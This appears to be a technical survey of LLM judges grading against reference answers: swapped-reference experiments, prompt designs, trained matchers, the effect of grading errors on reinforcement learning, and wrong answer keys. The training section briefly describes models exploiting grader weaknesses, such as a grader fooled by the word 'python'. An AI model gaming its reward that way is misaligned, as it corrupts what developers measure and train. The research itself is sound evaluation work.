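| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |

(The last two columns should average to the swapped accuracy. For the larger thinking model they average 84.5, slightly below the 85.2 that the paper gives.)

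GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the candidates that repeated the swapped reference. Recognizing that the two answers match takes no knowledge of science, so the rejections are failures to follow the reference. Lee and colleagues single out this pairing of a swapped reference with a matching candidate as the worst, and on SciQ it was the worst for nine of the thirteen judges.

The other four (GPT-5, Qwen-2.5-72B and the two thinking models) failed more often by accepting the true answer when it differed from the reference. GPT-4o's figures resemble those of a judge that accepts an answer only if it is true and matches the reference, while the smaller thinking model's resemble those of a judge that accepts an answer that meets either condition. Their overall accuracies are less than 9 points apart, but GPT-4o would mostly produce false negatives and the smaller thinking model false positives.

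Plausible swaps lowered accuracy much less. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Outside SciQ, eleven of the thirteen judges lost less than 6 points on every set, while GPT-4o lost up to 13 points and GPT-4.1 up to 11.

The kind of mistake also changed: with plausible swaps on SciQ, eleven judges failed most often by accepting the true answer when the false reference contradicted it. Qwen-2.5-72B did this 59% of the time. Leniency probably accounts for some of that, because the same judge accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers when given the original reference, even though it had separately said those answers were wrong. In one example, the original reference says Iceland "is made up of a series of" volcanoes and the swapped one says glaciers, and a lenient judge might accept either in place of the other. Subtracting that 31% leaves about 28 percentage points that belief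 could explain.

### Size, reasoning and newer judges

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. Their results support this if capability means the number of parameters. On random swaps of NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B did worse than Qwen-2.5-7B, with a gap of 30 points compared with 24. Qwen-3-30B also did worse than Qwen-3-4B, with a gap of 29 points compared with 24.

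But GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set and every kind of swap in the main comparison. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 14 points on SciQ's random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 49. The two versions have the same size and design, so training a model to reason seems to help a lot. It helped the 4-billion-parameter model much less on SciQ, where the loss shrank only from 44 to 40 points. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that size alone doesn't make a judge follow its reference, but some combination of size and training for reasoning nearly does. GPT-5 also reasons before answering, so its result can't show how much each contributes.

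GPT-5 dates from August 2025. More recent swap tests use different tasks, which limits what they can say about newer judges.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool, such as the ID of a rental car. A separate model read the full history of the task and wrote a reference stating the expected value and its source. The researchers then replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and changed nothing else. The four judges were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and two scoring models, CLM and Jev, which return only a probability.

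On two of the three test sets, the wrong values were mistakes that real models had made. On those sets, the swap lowered the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised their acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. Acceptance also fell by 11 to 54 points for correct values that the judges had accepted without a reference. On the third set, a rule had generated the wrong values, and the judges rarely accepted them without a reference. The swap raised acceptance of those wrong values by at most 20 points.

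These judges followed false references far more readily than GPT-4o did on SciQ. But a model doesn't learn a particular rental car's ID in training, so even if it saw the ID earlier in the prompt, it has no stored belief for the reference to contradict. Ma and colleagues show how judges behave when they have little relevant parametric knowledge, and leave general-purpose frontier models for later work.

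*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder swap. Its judges score whole sequences of tool calls, and a program with the true reference scores the same sequences. For two judges, the researchers replaced the reference with one from an entirely different task. On easy tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program 90.7% of the time with the true reference, 92.5% with the wrong one and 95.7% with none. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 96.6%, 95.5% and 95.6%.

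The figures don't fit well with Verma and colleagues' interpretation of the Gemini result as "pure anchoring", meaning that the judge clings to whatever reference it sees. A judge that followed a reference from another task would have marked almost every call as wrong, and its agreement with the program would have collapsed. It seems more likely that the mere presence of a reference in the prompt changed how Gemini graded. QwQ-32B graded about as well with the wrong reference as with none, so it probably ignored it. Both models are from 2025. An irrelevant reference is closer to the Joyce John II case than to the Jens Lehmann case.

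### Why judges refuse a false reference

Lee and colleagues also tested whether an unusual reference merely confuses the judge, by using the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" to an NQ-Open question about the word for separation of church and state, so "secularism" replaced the original reference, "separationism". With these swaps, the gap on NQ-Open fell to nearly zero.

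The judges could grade against a replacement reference when it agreed with them, so general confusion is an unlikely explanation. But comparing these swaps with the random ones overstates the effect of belief, because a judge's own answer is nearly always plausible, and plausible swaps already caused much smaller gaps than random ones. For GPT-4o, the fairer comparison is between a 13-point gap with plausible swaps and a gap near zero with its own answers. For most of the other judges, the plausible-swap gap on NQ-Open was already below 6 points, so agreement with the reference could not reduce it by much.

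For questions about people, every judge also showed a larger gap when the replacement name was famous than when it was obscure. The researchers drew the replacements from the 50 most viewed and 50 least viewed people in PopQA, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In the goalkeeper question, the famous replacement was Elizabeth II and the obscure one was Izumi Iimura.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to models' stronger associations with famous people. However, those associations are with the replacement rather than the right answer. A judge can rule out Elizabeth II as a World Cup goalkeeper without knowing who won the award. Some of the overrides in this experiment may therefore come from knowing only that the reference is false, which is a weaker dependence on belief than holding a rival answer.

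The third comparison uses the labels in FreshQA, which sort questions by how quickly their answers change. Gaps were small for fast-changing facts and larger for facts that never change. A model's belief about who currently holds a title warrants less confidence than its belief about which planet is largest. This pattern is convenient for developers because judges follow the reference most on the questions where their own beliefs are most likely to be out of date.

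An experiment with recorded speech shows the same pattern within a single judge. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the emotion or the language in a clip, and put a wrong label in the prompt as the reference. Without a reference, Gemini-3-Flash identified the language every time but the emotion in only 47% of clips. When given a wrong label, it never repeated the wrong language, but it repeated the wrong emotion in 58% to 85% of clips, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt.

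Unaided, GPT-Audio recognized 29% of emotions and 99% of languages. When given a wrong label, it repeated that label in 45% to 99% of clips for emotions and 10% to 27% for languages. Choosing at random among the wrong labels would match the given one 14% of the time for emotions and 33% for languages. The models in this experiment were naming a label instead of grading someone else's answer, and they had access to the audio. Still, the results of Park and colleagues fit the pattern from FreshQA, in which a judge is more likely to follow the reference when its own belief is weak than when it is strong.

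### Changing the prompt

If the judge overrides the reference because nobody has told it not to, a clearer prompt should help. Lee and colleagues tried four changes with GPT-4o:

- a direct instruction, which warns that the gold target may differ from the judge's own knowledge and tells it to use only the target;
- worked examples, including one in which Joyce John II is the gold target and a matching answer is correct;
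- step-by-step reasoning, limited to five bullet points, before the verdict;
- the same reasoning repeated several times, with a majority vote on the verdict.

The table gives the gap in percentage points for random and plausible swaps.

| Questions and swap | Standard prompt | Direct instruction | Worked examples | Reasoning | Reasoning with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
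| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction was the only change that helped in every row. It cut the gaps for random swaps by 30% to 40% but hardly affected those for plausible swaps. Even when instructed not to use outside knowledge, GPT-4o lost 34 points on SciQ. The worked examples did little to reduce the gaps for random swaps and slightly widened every gap for plausible ones.

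Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets, almost closing it on PopQA and FreshQA. For random swaps, it narrowed the gap on PopQA but widened it on the other three, including from 49 to 66 points on SciQ. Voting didn't undo these increases, and a majority vote can't help if the judge reaches the same objection in each round of reasoning.

Lee and colleagues read GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 random swaps that it had graded correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly with reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o put its own knowledge above the reference in its written reasoning. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The swapped reference and the candidate answer were both the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the reference was wrong and that the candidate repeated the error, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and graded the candidate as incorrect.

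The researchers selected these 50 verdicts because reasoning had made them wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often reasoning has this effect. They do suggest why the effect depends on the swap. Working through the question can lead the judge to reject Bing Russell because the answer makes no sense, whereas a plausible replacement is harder to fault.

This seems to conflict with the good results of the thinking models, but those models learned to reason in training, while GPT-4o was following an instruction to write a few bullet points. Lee and colleagues tested all the prompts on GPT-4o alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether prompting GPT-5 to reason would help or hurt it. GPT-4o was also among the worst judges on plausible swaps, so it had more room to improve than most.

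The wording of the basic grading prompt also affects the gap. On SciQ, GPT-4o's gap was 74 points for random swaps and 44 for plausible ones with an older published prompt, compared with 49 and 22 with the SimpleQA prompt. Developers should therefore test a judge with the same prompt it will use for grading.

### The case against absurd references

A fair objection to the random swaps is that they measure how judges react to nonsense, and that a judge isn't much at fault for refusing to follow a nonsensical reference. No sensible dataset names Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper of 2006, and a person grading with that reference would probably suspect a mistake in the file and ask someone about it.

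Lee and colleagues reply that the strangeness is deliberate, because they needed a controlled conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge. They argue that a judge should grade against the reference it receives, however implausible. They add that facts change, and that some datasets contain false answers on purpose to test whether a model can reason from them.

The reply works if the question is whether a judge follows its instructions. A developer who supplies a standard needs to know that the judge will apply it, and GPT-4o often didn't. It also gave no warning that a reference looked suspicious, because the prompt included no grade for that. To a developer who saw only the grades, the candidate model would seem to be failing science questions.

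The reply is weaker if the question is how many grades will be wrong in ordinary use. Mistaken references in real datasets are more likely to resemble a plausible swap, such as Jens Lehmann, than a random one, such as Joyce John II, and with plausible swaps most judges lost only a few points outside SciQ. So the random-swap figures are better read as a stress test than as an expected error rate. Whether the judge ought to defer when it rightly suspects the reference is a separate question.

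### Overriding a correct reference

All the swapped references are deliberately false, so when GPT-4o refuses to accept Joyce John II, it breaks its instructions but has the facts right. A developer with gold answers worries instead that the judge might accept a wrong answer because it believes that answer, such as $295 for Benjamin's books when the reference correctly gives $280.

The closest case in Lee and colleagues' data is the set of questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. On these questions, a judge given the original reference must accept a candidate it disagrees with and reject one that repeats its own answer. The gap for these questions was close to zero, but the paper doesn't report the two accuracies behind it. A judge with 98% accuracy under both references would have the same gap as one with 70% under both.

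The results for the whole of NQ-Open set a lower bound on how often the judge managed the first of those tasks, accepting an answer it disagrees with. GPT-5's own answer differed from the original reference on 351 of the 1,000 questions. When given the original references, it accepted 99.7% of the candidates that matched them, so it rejected about three. Even if all three came from the 351 questions, it accepted 348 of those candidates, or 99.1%. The same calculation gives minimums of 96.7% for Qwen-3-30B and 83.2% for GPT-4o.

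With random swaps on the same set, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the matching candidates. Disagreement with a reference is therefore not enough to make a judge reject it. A judge probably rejects a reference only when it has high confidence in its own answer or can detect that the reference can't be right. The disagreement may also have been slight on many of the 351 questions. GPT-5 is unlikely to be plainly wrong about a third of these questions, and search queries are often vague enough to have several reasonable answers.

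The second task, rejecting its own answer, matters for Benjamin's books, but the near-zero gap is weaker evidence about this task. We would expect that gap from a judge that drops its own answer whenever the gold answer differs, but also from one that treats "separationism" and "secularism" as the same thing and accepts either answer, whichever one is the reference. The second judge would make many mistakes under both references, and they would cancel out in the gap.

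*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) gives absolute figures for a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, and calculated the answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 candidate answers, of which about a fifth were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 graded them all with and without the calculated answer. When it was given the calculated answer, it was also given a rule for how close a number had to be.

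| Claude Opus 5.5 | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| Correct answers rejected | 30.7% | 2.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.557 | 0.982 |

The reference cut false positives from about 400 answers to about 4, and false negatives from about 280 to about 20. The most persuasive wrong answers came from a system that queried the database directly. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers without a reference and 0.8% with one. Some of the remaining errors may be overrides and others slips in comparing numbers, but even if all were overrides, there would be very few.

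Smaller judges made many more mistakes with the same references. Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Han and colleagues didn't test whether these wrong verdicts agreed with the judge's own answers, so the mistakes may come from comparing answers with the reference poorly rather than from the judge's beliefs.

Claude's result is reassuring about correct references, but it is probably weak evidence about firm false beliefs. A model is unlikely to remember the median efficiency of hundreds of experimental devices. Claude may have accepted those wrong answers only because they looked reasonable, which would give it no strong reason to resist a gold answer. The same applies to the large gains that Krumdick and colleagues found from expert references on questions their judges couldn't answer.

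The speech experiment has a similar limit. When Park and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the correct emotion label, its accuracy rose from 47% to 96%, so it adopted the label for nearly all the clips it would otherwise have got wrong. But it was already unsure about emotions, which is also why it repeated so many false labels.

Overrides do occur with ordinary references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a hand check of 30 verdicts that Gemini-2.5-Flash gave when given a single reference answer per question. The only error found was an override. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the candidate answered that the two children have no names. The question's annotators had meant something else, such as who plays the girl in the 2003 film. Gemini accepted the answer based on its own knowledge of the story. It broke the rule, but its reading of the question was arguably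 the more natural one, so this isn't a clear case of a false belief overriding a correct reference.

A direct test would need questions on which the judge is confidently wrong. A researcher could ask each question many times, keep those where the judge always gives the same wrong answer, and have it grade that answer with the gold answer in the prompt. A second judge that doesn't share the mistake would serve as a control. Lee and colleagues' own-answer swaps already contain candidate cases, so part of the test would only require reporting the judge's accuracy when it grades its own wrong answer against the gold answer. Finding enough questions would be harder, because the strongest judges have few confident false beliefs on standard test sets.

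## Making the judge compare answers instead of solving the problem again

A developer can't find every question on which a judge is confidently wrong, but can set up the grading so that the judge has less need for its own answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models the behavior this setup has to prevent, in which the judge solves the question again and so can grade only as well as it can solve. Its model covers questions with one right answer and assumes that the candidate's working doesn't influence the judge's, which wasn't true when GPT-4 graded answers to the question about Benjamin's books.

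Giving the judge more evidence helps much less than giving it the answer. On the solar-cell questions, Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to eight retrieved passages, plus any database queries behind the candidate answer. A few passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices, and the judge's kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576. With the calculated answer, it was 0.982.

To discourage a judge from solving a question when it already has a reference answer, developers change the information the judge receives, the instructions in the prompt, or the model used to compare the answers.

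### Matching before judging

A program that compares two strings has no belief about the answer, so the verdicts it settles don't depend on the judge's beliefs. If it settles 70 of 100 answers, the judge's beliefs can affect at most the other 30 verdicts.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* grades search questions by first using a program to look for an exact match between the model's extracted answer and a list of accepted answers. If the program finds one, the answer counts as correct and the judge never sees it. Otherwise the judge, gpt-5.6-luna, checks the answer and can accept "USA" when the list has "United States". The exception is BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions with long free-form answers, where the judge grades every answer.

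With this order, the judge can't reject an answer that repeats the reference word for word. It can still reject a paraphrase, or accept a different answer because it believes that answer is correct.

The main problem with matching rules is that they reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. In maths, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance also depends on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were mathematically identical to the reference. False positives are rare, but one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference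 was 10,000 or more.

The developer therefore has to decide which failures to send to the judge. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, collected answers from 36 models on 15 tasks and asked the models to end with "Final answer:" so that a program could extract the answer. In one setup, a second grader took over only when the program couldn't extract anything. On questions about a passage, this raised accuracy from 73.0% to 75.2%, while the second grader alone reached 89.2%. The gain was small because the program had usually extracted the answer but failed to match it to the reference. For Gemma-3 27B, failed matches lowered the measured score by 28.7 points, while failed extraction barely lowered it.

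Sending every non-match to the judge, as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* does, would recover more correct answers, but it also gives the judge more chances to accept wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and the program accepts 50 of the correct ones. The judge then sees 10 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of the wrong answers, it will accept 4 of them and recover at most 10 correct ones.

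### Telling the judge only to match

For answers that still reach a judge, the prompt can limit the judge to only comparing them with the reference. The BrowseComp-Plus prompt in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* instructs the judge not to attempt the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much the wording of the judge's prompt matters. With their RefMatch prompt, the judge decides which of two answers is more similar to the reference. It first identifies which parts of the reference are essential to the task, and it must not count shared words alone as a match. Their RefEval prompt gives the judge more freedom. The judge decides which answer follows the instruction better, and can use the reference as an example of a good answer and a way to check facts.

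They tested eleven open-weight judges on 1,385 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The table gives average agreement with the human choices across five datasets.

| Prompt | Reference | What the judge is asked to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | No | Pick the better answer | 72.3% |
| Ref-Free | No | Pick the better answer, checking facts and brevity | 73.7% |
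| LLMBar-Ref | Yes | Pick the better answer, with little guidance on the reference | 74.0% |
| HREF-Ref | Yes | Pick the better answer, using the reference for some criteria | 74.8% |
| RefMatch | Yes | Pick the answer more similar to the reference | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Yes | Pick the better answer, using the reference as a benchmark | 79.1% |

RefMatch beat the two prompts without a reference by 5.4 and 4.0 points, and the two that merely include one by 3.7 and 2.9 points. Adding a reference to the LLMBar prompt with little guidance gained only 1.7 points, so the instructions seem to matter more than the reference itself. RefMatch also tells the judge to penalize extra content, which may account for some of its gain.

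RefEval's lead suggests that strict matching lowers a judge's score on open-ended tasks, where a good answer needn't resemble the reference. The effect was larger when GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself. It scored 84.6% with RefMatch, 86.8% with Ref-Free and 87.6% with RefEval. Its own references gave it no new knowledge, and the matching instruction limited its use of the knowledge it already had.

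On the dataset built to mislead judges, human-edited references raised GPT-4o's RefMatch score slightly, from 84.2% to 85.9%, just above the 85.4% it scored without a reference. An expert had edited the references for 23 of the 319 pairs, all chosen from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits were more likely to raise its score than to lower it.

These scores measure the judges' accuracy, not how much they relied on their own beliefs, because Shi and colleagues didn't swap the references. They also report that RefEval raised average agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. That could mean the judges relied less on their own beliefs, but more accurate judges agree more often anyway. If two judges made independent mistakes, a rise in accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% would by itself raise their agreement by nearly 6 percentage points.

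RefMatch also leaves the question in the prompt, so the judge can still solve it. Telling GPT-4o not to use outside knowledge only partly stopped it from overriding swapped references.

### Leaving out the question

A judge that isn't shown the question has little to form a belief about. If it only has to decide whether "Joyce John II" and "Joyce John II" are the same person, nothing in the task points it to Gianluigi Buffon. The verdict becomes *J*(*r*, *c*), with no question *q* from which the judge could work out its own belief *b*.

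Hiding the question from the judge works best with short answers. A full-sentence answer such as "Joyce John II won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup" reveals the question. The developer would have to extract the name first, which can introduce errors.

Some answers can't be compared without the question:

| Question | Reference | Candidate | What the question settles |
|---|---|---|---|
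| How many dollars does Benjamin pay? | 280 | 28,000 cents | The unit of the reference |
| Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics? | Paris | France | How specific the answer must be |
| Did the company make a profit? | Yes | It earned $3 million more than it spent | What "yes" refers to |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the cost by training the same small matcher with and without the question.

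| Task | Rules only | Matcher with question | Matcher without question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% | 84.2% |
| Maths | 87.3% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Leaving out the question didn't lower the matcher's score in maths, where most answers are complete in themselves, but lowered it by 5 points on questions about a passage. Even on those questions, the matcher scored well above the rules.

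There is also some evidence for larger, general-purpose judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that removing the question from the prompts of two Qwen2.5 judges made them accept far fewer responses that contained no real answer, often none in maths. It recommends leaving the question out for maths but advises caution for general reasoning. Neither comparison used swapped references, so the expected fall in overrides is untested.

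A milder option is to keep the question but hide the material needed to answer it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, the judge sees the question, reference, rubric and candidate answer but by default not the image or other media, so it can't decide again what they show. The prompt also tells the judge to treat the reference as true if the two disagree. The judge can still get the units and scope from the question, but hiding the media protects the verdict only when the question can't be answered from general knowledge.

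### Small models trained to match

As Chandak and colleagues found on MATH, a small model can match short answers well. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of judges on 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong answer. At least two people labelled every answer. A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong models split three to two.

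The table gives accuracy in percent. xVerify and CompassVerifier are models trained to check answers against a reference, and math-verify is a rule-based program.

| Judge | Standard set, no reference | Standard set, with reference | Hard set, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2 | 93.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0 | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1 | 81.1 | 51.5 |
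| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5 | 44.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | – | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| xVerify-0.5B | – | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| xVerify-8B | – | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | – | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| math-verify | – | 67.0 | 76.0 |

With a reference, Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better than Qwen3-235B did without one, despite having less than a hundredth as many parameters. But a reference didn't help Llama-3.2-1B, which scored below chance (50%) with or without one.

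On the standard set, training models to match answers made up for much of their disadvantage in size. xVerify-0.5B beat the larger Qwen3-1.7B, and xVerify-8B came close to GPT-4o. The best general judges still beat all the trained matchers in the table.

The trained matchers look much stronger on the hard set, but those scores call for caution. Since 70.9% of the answers in that set are wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would score almost as high as GPT-4o, which scored 72.6%. This also means that math-verify's strictness raises its score there. Yan and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to select the disputed answers, which puts those two judges at a disadvantage. xVerify-8B was also uneven, scoring 93.5% on multiple-choice answers but 69.1% on numbers, where math-verify scored 84.5%.

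Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an even smaller matcher, with 210 million parameters. It is an encoder, a model that reads a text and returns a score instead of writing a reply. Training it on about a million combinations of question, candidate and reference took roughly 20 GPU hours, and it grades an answer in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop chip. The table compares it with general judges, in percent. "Trained 0.6B" is the small Qwen-3 model after training on the same data.

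| Test | Rules only | Qwen-3 0.6B | Trained 0.6B | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1 | 50.2 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 65.9 | 82.0 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| SQuAD-v2 (passages) | 72.3 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| DROP (passages) | 77.0 | 69.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 94.4 | 71.2 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
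| MATH (maths) | 73.3 | 58.7 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.7 |

The encoder roughly matched judges about 60 times its size, including on GPQA, which wasn't in its training data. Training on the right task mattered. JudgeLM-33B, trained to score answers in general, reached only 66.6% on MMLU and 45.5% on MATH.

A larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled both the training answers and the test answers, which gave the encoder an advantage over the general judges because it could learn how that model tends to label. People agreed with 97.5% of a sample of 3,212 labels, so this advantage probably doesn't explain much of the encoder's 8-point lead on SQuAD-v2, unless the disagreements were concentrated in that kind of task.

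These scores don't show whether small matchers override the reference less often. In Lee and colleagues' swap tests, being small didn't reliably help general-purpose models. Small general judges also compare answers less well on the solar-cell questions, where they probably have no belief about the answer. Given the calculated answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the correct ones.

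There is more reason to expect the encoder to override the reference rarely, because it has little stored knowledge and can't write out a solution before its verdict. But the training data may not teach it to follow the reference. When every reference in the data is correct, judging by the reference and judging by the truth give the same labels, so training doesn't penalize a model for relying on its own knowledge. A model with 210 million parameters probably knows too little to gain much from doing so, but a matcher with 32 billion might. Adding swapped references to the training data, with labels that follow them, would make the two rules give different labels. Those labels would have to be set when the examples are built, because a labelling model could pass on its own overrides.

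### What grading errors do in training

Developers also use judges and matchers to train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Grading errors then affect what the model learns as well as its reported score.

Let FP be the false positive rate and FN the false negative rate. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference between them is what the model can learn from:

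*Y* = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

This is called Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi explain that the learning signal scales with it, provided the errors are random. Some training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which adds another factor. At *Y* = 1 grading is perfect, at 0 the rewards carry no information, and below 0 they favour wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

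| | Rule checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negative rate | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Average reward for a correct answer | 0.896 | 0.838 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.336 |
| *Y* | 0.896 | 0.502 |

Suppose the model writes eight answers and four are correct. When the language model grades them, the expected group average is (4 × 0.838 + 4 × 0.336) / 8 = 0.587. On average, a correct answer scores 0.251 above that and a wrong one 0.251 below. Both distances would be 0.5 with perfect grading, so this grader halves the signal. The rule checker keeps about 90% of the signal, even though it rejects one correct answer in ten.

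On the solar-cell questions, references raise *Y* from 0.58 to 0.98 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.13 to 0.73 for Qwen3-14B. Half the answers in the standard VerifyBench set are correct, so *Y* there is twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives a rise from 0.58 to 0.92 for Qwen3-32B.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* models the judge as re-solving the question, which suggests why *Y* is low without a reference. If the judge solves the question with probability *c* and accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects correct answers at a rate of 1 − *c*. If it also never makes the same mistake as the candidate, it accepts no wrong answers, and *Y* equals *c*. Shared mistakes lead it to accept some wrong answers, which lowers *Y*.

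Yan and colleagues tested whether a grader's VerifyBench score predicts how well it works in training by using five graders to train the same small model on maths problems. Graders with higher scores generally produced larger gains, and weak ones could make the model worse. Shi and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge its own answers during training, so the judge and the model being trained had the same beliefs. The model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, after training with RefEval and references from DeepSeek-V3, compared with 67.5 after training without references.

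*Y* doesn't capture everything that affects training. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, models trained to write code with *Y* at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Random errors can do surprisingly little harm. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

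A judge's false beliefs cause systematic errors. A judge that believes Benjamin's books cost $295 will reward that answer every time, and a model that already tends to give it will learn to give it more often. The closest experiment in the review used a model's own wrong answers as references for training. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell as the share of these references grew, and was 9 points lower when they replaced all the other references, even though about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers later proved correct.

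The worst grading errors are those a model can trigger on any question. When researchers made a grader accept any answer containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean grading. A model might also be able to exploit a grader's general willingness to accept plausible answers across many questions, which it can't do with a false belief about one total. Gupta and Joshi report that one reference-free grader went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the models writing them became stronger. Error rates measured before training can therefore become outdated, so a developer should remeasure them on the model's current answers.

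## When the reference answer is wrong

The more closely a judge follows its reference, the more of the reference's errors it repeats. If the reference answer for Benjamin's books is a mistaken $295, only a judge that overrides it can grade the answers correctly. Leaving out the question or using a small matcher removes the verdict's dependence on the judge's beliefs, but it also removes a possible safeguard against such errors.

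The effect of wrong references on a model's score is easy to estimate. Suppose a share *k* of the references is correct and the model answers a share *m* of the questions correctly. If the model's mistakes are independent of the errors in the references and never match them, a faithful judge will give it a score of *m* × *k*. With *k* at 95%, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 85.5%.

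### Errors in answer keys

In 2024, Inflection AI pointed out that many of the reference answers in MT-Bench were incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues then checked the 40 references for maths and reasoning, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

One of these questions asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula is

area = ½ |*x*₁(*y*₂ − *y*₃) + *x*₂(*y*₃ − *y*₁) + *x*₃(*y*₁ − *y*₂)|

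The three terms are 0 × (1 − 3) = 0, −1 × (3 − 0) = −3 and 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. They add up to −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 set up the formula correctly but wrote the second term as +3, which cancelled the third. It concluded that the area was 0 and that the three points lay on a line. A judge that followed this reference would fail every model that got the area right.

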